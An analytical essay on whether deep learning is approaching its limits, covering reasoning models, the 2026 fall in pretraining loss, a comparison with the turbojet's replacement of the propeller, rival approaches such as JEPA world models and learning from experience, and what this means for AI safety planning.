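Models still became much more capable during the flat years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. In the process, the models learn to check their results and abandon approaches that aren't working.

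Lorica cites a 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The two models have almost equal pretraining loss, so the gap gives an idea of the size of the effect. On Epoch's own list, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while pretraining loss hardly changed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures included the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time and a combination of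 several mathematics tests.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that developers train for. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

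Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. At GPT-4's loss, 10,000 tokens of new code contain about 13,000 bits that the model could not predict. Most of those bits are irrelevant to solving a given problem, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it helps explain why reinforcement learning can use so much computation.

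Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success to learn from. A better base model that solves it once in ten needs only ten. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. Reinforcement learning could keep improving models for a while on much the same base, but a better base was still useful.

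Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and the share may differ at companies with closed models.

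### Why loss fell in 2026

Delayed scaling is the simplest explanation. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem when it had both unused improvements and much more computing power. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Further large runs could then have followed quickly. gw says other explanations have to do better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

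Some arithmetic supports gw. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-6 Astra's at nearly 10²⁷, about 50 times as many. The computation needed to lower loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no training can remove. Using the exponent of 0.175 for the rest, the fall would take about 5 times the computation if the floor is 0.3, 14 times if it is 0.5, and 44 times if it is 0.6. Extra computation could account for the whole fall in any of these cases. If the floor were 0.7, however, the fall would take about 1,300 times the computation, and better methods would have to account for a large part of it. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from other kinds of text.

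Better data must have helped too. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design to the efficiency of small models between 2019 and 2025. But those gains built up over six years, so they can't easily explain a break in a single month unless OpenAI saved up its improvements and used them all at once. In that case, better data would be more a part of gw's explanation than a rival to it.

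The most consequential possibility is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigators found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing.

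Doubling the pace of progress would take a large increase in the researchers' output. Better methods are only one source of progress, and growth in computing power is the other. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

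√(labour × computation for experiments)

so labour would have to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

Outsiders can't check the main evidence, because METR's public report omits most of what the investigators found most informative. Cotra had not seen the omitted material either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different reading of the public scores. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may simply have started benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

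That dispute isn't directly about pretraining, since the scores also reflect reinforcement learning. The timing of OpenAI's fall counts somewhat against AI-assisted research as its initial cause. Mowshowitz dates the improvement to GPT-5.3, and OpenAI released a version of that model on 5 February 2026. Large training runs probably take three or four months, so people must have made most of the decisions behind the model in 2025, with help from weaker AI. AI assistance is a more plausible contributor to models released later in 2026.

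Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That chart would help a lot in distinguishing the explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the earlier models' curve, more computation caused the fall. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better data or methods, although the chart would not show whether people or AI systems found them.

### The verdict on the late-2024 claims

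OpenAI's record refutes the claim that pretraining had stopped producing better models. Sutskever's prediction failed within about 14 months of his talk, or within three months if GPT-4.5 counts. The record does not refute his premise about data, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the text used to train its 2026 models was written by people. Synthetic data, which Sutskever had named as one of the ways forward, could have taken the place of human text. If so, he was right about human data, and his main mistake was expecting pretraining to end without more of it.

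Some experts still think that scaling is reaching its limits, including the panel behind a November 2026 report from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University. The panel must have done most of its work before OpenAI released the loss figures on 22 November. The claim now looks wrong if it refers to pretraining loss. It is easier to defend if it refers to cost, because GPT-4.5 worked but failed commercially, and because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of computation.

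The 2026 pace can't last indefinitely either. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to a floor of 0.5 in under two years and to zero, which is impossible, in under five. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the decline should slow soon. With a floor of 0.5 and computation growing fivefold a year, loss would fall by about 0.06 over the next year, or by about 0.10 if training methods also became three times as efficient. A fall of 0.15 or more would be hard to explain as catching up, unless the floor is much lower or OpenAI increased its computation unusually fast.

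## Whether the turbojet case carries over to deep learning

Pretraining was still improving in late 2026, so no functional failure was forcing developers to look for an alternative. The case for seeking one has to rest on theoretically predicted limits alone, as the case for replacing the propeller did in 1930. The table scores these limits on the five conditions for a strong presumptive anomaly. "Not met" includes cases where nobody has shown that a condition holds.

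| Prediction | Well-tested theory | Covers the whole class | Users want to go there | Rival on paper | No way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propellers fail near the speed of sound (1930) | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Human text runs out | Partly met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Diminishing returns | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Compounding error | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
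| Serial limit | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Abstraction barrier | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met |

### Comparing the limits with the propeller's

Of the predicted limits on deep learning, only the serial limit has a theory as good as the one for propellers. By 1930 experimenters had measured the losses on blade sections and on complete propellers, and could explain them. The serial limit follows from a theorem and a widely accepted assumption. The forecast that text will run out combines well-tested scaling laws with an estimate of the stock of text, and that estimate rose about 27-fold in two years. The speed of sound has never needed such a large correction. Of the other three limits, only diminishing returns rest on repeated measurements.

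The propeller's limit did not cover every propeller, because thin metal blades lost much less efficiency than thick wooden ones. Most of the limits on deep learning are narrower still. A shortage of human text, for example, restricts only training on human text. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case in which AI researchers overestimated the reach of a limit. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that shallow neural networks could not handle complex tasks, which persuaded two generations of researchers to largely avoid neural networks. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the many-layered networks that eventually succeeded. The serial limit is easy to overestimate in the same way, since it applies only to a fixed number of passes through the network.

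Users clearly want to do things that most of these limits would constrain. Diminishing returns are an odd case, because that limit takes effect when customers stop paying. The serial limit matters only for problems that have no good parallel or approximate solution, and it is unclear how many such problems people need to solve.

AI developers are also much closer to their predicted limit than aircraft designers were. At 3.5% growth a year, aircraft speeds would have taken about 27 years to rise from 200 mph to 500 mph. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would reach the central estimate of the stock of text in about two years. If the limit were firm, AI developers would have far less time to prepare a replacement.

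None of the limits on deep learning meets the last condition, because developers can already get at least partly around each one they can measure, using synthetic text, better algorithms, automatic tests and step-by-step reasoning. Aircraft designers also had ways around the losses at propeller tips, but they never found one for the weight of piston engines.

### The missing rival

By 1930 Griffith's colleagues had measured efficiencies of up to 91% on a small rig, and Whittle soon had calculations for a complete engine at 500 mph. A strong rival to deep learning would need similar support before anyone has built it at full size, giving researchers a reason to expect it to work where deep learning fails.

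Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs and considers large language models a dead end. LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will develop and can use the predictions to plan. The design LeCun favours, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict one representation from another. Because it doesn't predict every pixel or word, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

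*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) advanced the theory of JEPAs. It considers a world with hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed. The network receives only observations, such as camera images, that depend on these variables in some unknown way. Training pulls together the representations of related observations, such as nearby video frames. It also keeps the overall distribution of representations Gaussian (bell-shaped), so that they can't all become the same.

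Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of ρ between two related observations. A distortion of it that behaves like a polynomial of degree d then has a correlation of

ρ^d

If ρ is 0.9, an undistorted variable has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic distortion has one of 0.81 and a cubic distortion has one of 0.73. Training favours high correlations, so the best possible network recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation. Klindt and colleagues also prove that plans made with this representation are as good as plans made with the true variables, provided the rotation does not change the cost of a plan.

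Within the class of worlds the theorem covers, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) adds that the theory does not establish that a network can learn how the world responds to actions, which is what a planner most needs to know. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does include actions, and links pretraining errors to how far the resulting plans fall short of the best ones. But none of these results shows that language models must fail at planning. World models can also accumulate errors when they predict many steps ahead, much as LeCun says language models do.

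*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) directly compares JEPAs with next-token prediction. It measures how often a text model's representations and an image network's agree on which items are most alike. A text JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same level of agreement. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154.

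The gain in efficiency is impressive, but few customers pay for this task. The network can tell which texts and pictures belong together, but it can't write a program. In one method from the follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), the JEPA supplements an ordinary language model instead of replacing it. The language model receives descriptions based on the JEPA's representations and then answers the questions.

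David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed another route in a 2025 essay. They argued that human data was becoming a limit and that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. This route has the best precedent, because AlphaGo first learned from human games but later versions reached superhuman strength by playing only against themselves.

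Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won, but most paid work has no such rule. Genewein and colleagues write that AI systems may stop improving if developers can't supply good enough feedback quickly enough, which they call the evaluation problem. No theory shows that learning from experience will overcome this problem. For now, the proposed successor looks like more reinforcement learning, which developers already use to train language models.

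Hybrids combine neural networks with explicit rules or symbols. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), for example, proposes a partly symbolic predictor for robots. Hybrids are attractive because a program that follows exact rules doesn't make small random errors that could compound. Logic guarantees correct conclusions from correct rules and premises, but it doesn't explain how a machine can learn the right rules for a messy situation. Leading developers have already adopted the most useful part of the idea by having their models run compilers and proof checkers.

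Serious arguments support all three routes, but nobody has produced an equivalent of Bramson's report on Whittle's engine, which estimated how the complete system would perform in conditions where the old one was expected to fail.

### Companies that expect a successor

Investors have still put billions of dollars into these ideas. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding and that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current models are brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' head of world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

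Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment. Three of its new recruits had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II.

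Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has said very little about its approach. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia's $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*, writes that it had published no model and sold no product in two years, although Nvidia had reportedly invested $5 billion. The company had already raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Emulate, founded by former DeepMind researchers who worked on the world model Genie, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

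Induction Labs posed the most direct challenge to a leading language model by letting a model choose what to explore and training it on the resulting experience. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at command-line tasks it had not trained on. The result is encouraging evidence for learning from experience, but it comes from a single benchmark, and OpenAI had released stronger models by then.

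AMI Labs, Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence have together raised about $10 billion, if the report about Nvidia is right, whereas Power Jets started with £2,000. But $10 billion is small for the AI industry, which attracted about $96 billion of private investment worldwide in 2023, according to Leech and colleagues. None of the new companies had publicly shown a system that could match the best language models across a wide range of tasks by late 2026.

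### What a change would replace

Like language models, JEPAs and most modern systems that learn from experience are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts their weights. If either approach succeeds, developers could stop pretraining on human text but keep much of the rest, as turboprop designers replaced the piston engine but kept the propeller.

Whether that would count as a new paradigm depends on the definition, and two Google DeepMind reports with three authors in common define the current paradigm differently. Genewein and colleagues define it as pretraining large transformers on human data and then fine-tuning them, after which their weights stay fixed. Pretraining by reinforcement learning or building in an explicit world model could then be a paradigm shift. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader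 definition, which includes any approach built on more computation and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that make better use of both. Under that definition, AMI Labs and Ineffable would be working within the current paradigm.

The narrower definition makes a shift more likely, but also less dramatic. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. If pretraining received only half of a fixed training budget, the compute-optimal amount of text would fall by about 29%. Human text could gradually become less important in this way, without developers abandoning it at any one moment.

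### How far the analogy holds

The turbojet case fits these founders' motives well. LeCun, Silver and Sutskever all had great success with deep learning, and they started their companies while it was improving quickly. They were responding to a limit they expected, or to a method they thought would do better, not to a failure that customers had noticed. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a similar change of view in Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel in the eighth year of studying language models that the work was reaching a dead end. Constant's concept applies to these decisions even if the predictions of limits turn out to be wrong.

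The turbojet case is much weaker as a basis for forecasting. It is only one case, and because the five conditions come from it, it can't confirm that they predict anything. The computer, lithography, disk and fertiliser cases are better evidence of whether the conditions predict anything, and they give little reason to expect a radically different technology to take over when predicted.

Software also changes faster than engines. Whittle's idea took well over a decade to reach a fighter squadron, while an AI developer can test a new training method in months. This speed helps a rival reach the market, but it also helps established companies copy the rival's best ideas before the rival has a product.

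Software can't advance as quickly, however, when an idea needs different hardware. Neural networks date from the 1960s but became dominant only in the 2010s. Leech and colleagues cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker's explanation that neural networks won a "hardware lottery" because graphics chips developed for video games happened to suit them. Today's challengers don't have to wait for suitable hardware. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that Ineffable will rent the latest Nvidia chips from Google.

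The leading AI companies have also done more to develop alternatives than most engine firms did before 1935. LeCun developed JEPAs at Meta, and Google DeepMind paid for AlphaStar and Genie. If one of these approaches succeeds, an established company could probably adopt it, as Rolls-Royce adopted the jet. But the departures of LeCun, Silver and the Genie researchers suggest that people who want to pursue an alternative full-time may find it easier to do so elsewhere.

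Unlike a piston engine, AI could speed up the search for its own successor. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu has attributed much of the company's recent progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). This could shorten the time to a new paradigm, or it could produce new ways around the limits of the old one. I think the second is more likely at first, because the companies whose AI is best at research are mostly using it to improve language models. Either way, the history of engines is of little use for estimating when a new paradigm will arrive.

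### Planning for either outcome

AI safety researchers have to choose methods now, without knowing which kind of system they will need to make safe. Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable for the foreseeable future, which they call the current paradigm continuation assumption. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers could apply to existing training methods at short notice.

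They identify two objections that would defeat the assumption. One is that the current paradigm will "hit a wall" before AI becomes capable of severe harm. They reply that computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until 2030, and that this growth should continue to produce more capable AI. Evidence since their report was published in April 2025 has supported this reply.

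The other objection is that a new paradigm will replace the current one. Shah and colleagues answer that the current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and capital, that steady progress reduces the incentive to fund alternatives, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise. The last point still held in late 2026, but the other two look weaker. A rival that runs on the same chips can use much of the existing infrastructure, which reduces the head start, and investors funded AMI Labs and Ineffable generously despite steady progress. Shah and colleagues also note that the rising cost of training gives people a reason to look for a cheaper paradigm, much as the weight of piston engines gave aircraft designers a reason to look for a different engine.

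A stall in deep learning would do much less damage to their plan than a new paradigm would. If progress stalls, much of their research loses its relevance, but the danger it was meant to address also shrinks. If a new paradigm takes over, AI may keep becoming more capable while many of the safety methods no longer fit, and they say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. Their broad definition of the current paradigm limits this risk. The plan depends on being able to judge an AI system's actions and train it on those judgements, which should still be possible for a system that learns from experience. Their two examples of a true alternative are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds.

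In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scaling, a paradigm shift, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Progress could occur on all four at once, and a gain on one could help the others. A shortage of text would mainly slow scaling, and they expect it to be a "friction" rather than a fundamental barrier if developers can use more computation to generate enough data.

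Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They also recommend that governments agree in advance on observable events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. That event would show that progress had sped up, but not necessarily that developers had changed how they build AI. A better sign of such a change would be a system trained mostly without human text that matched the leading models on a broad set of tasks at a similar cost.

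Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are likely to come after developers reach the limit of what extending current methods can achieve. If so, progress would slow first, and planners could treat the slowdown as a warning. But the jet pioneers started work while piston aircraft were still improving, and AMI Labs and Ineffable have likewise started while language models are still improving. A slowdown may therefore come too late to serve as a warning, so planners should also follow the results of groups working on alternatives.
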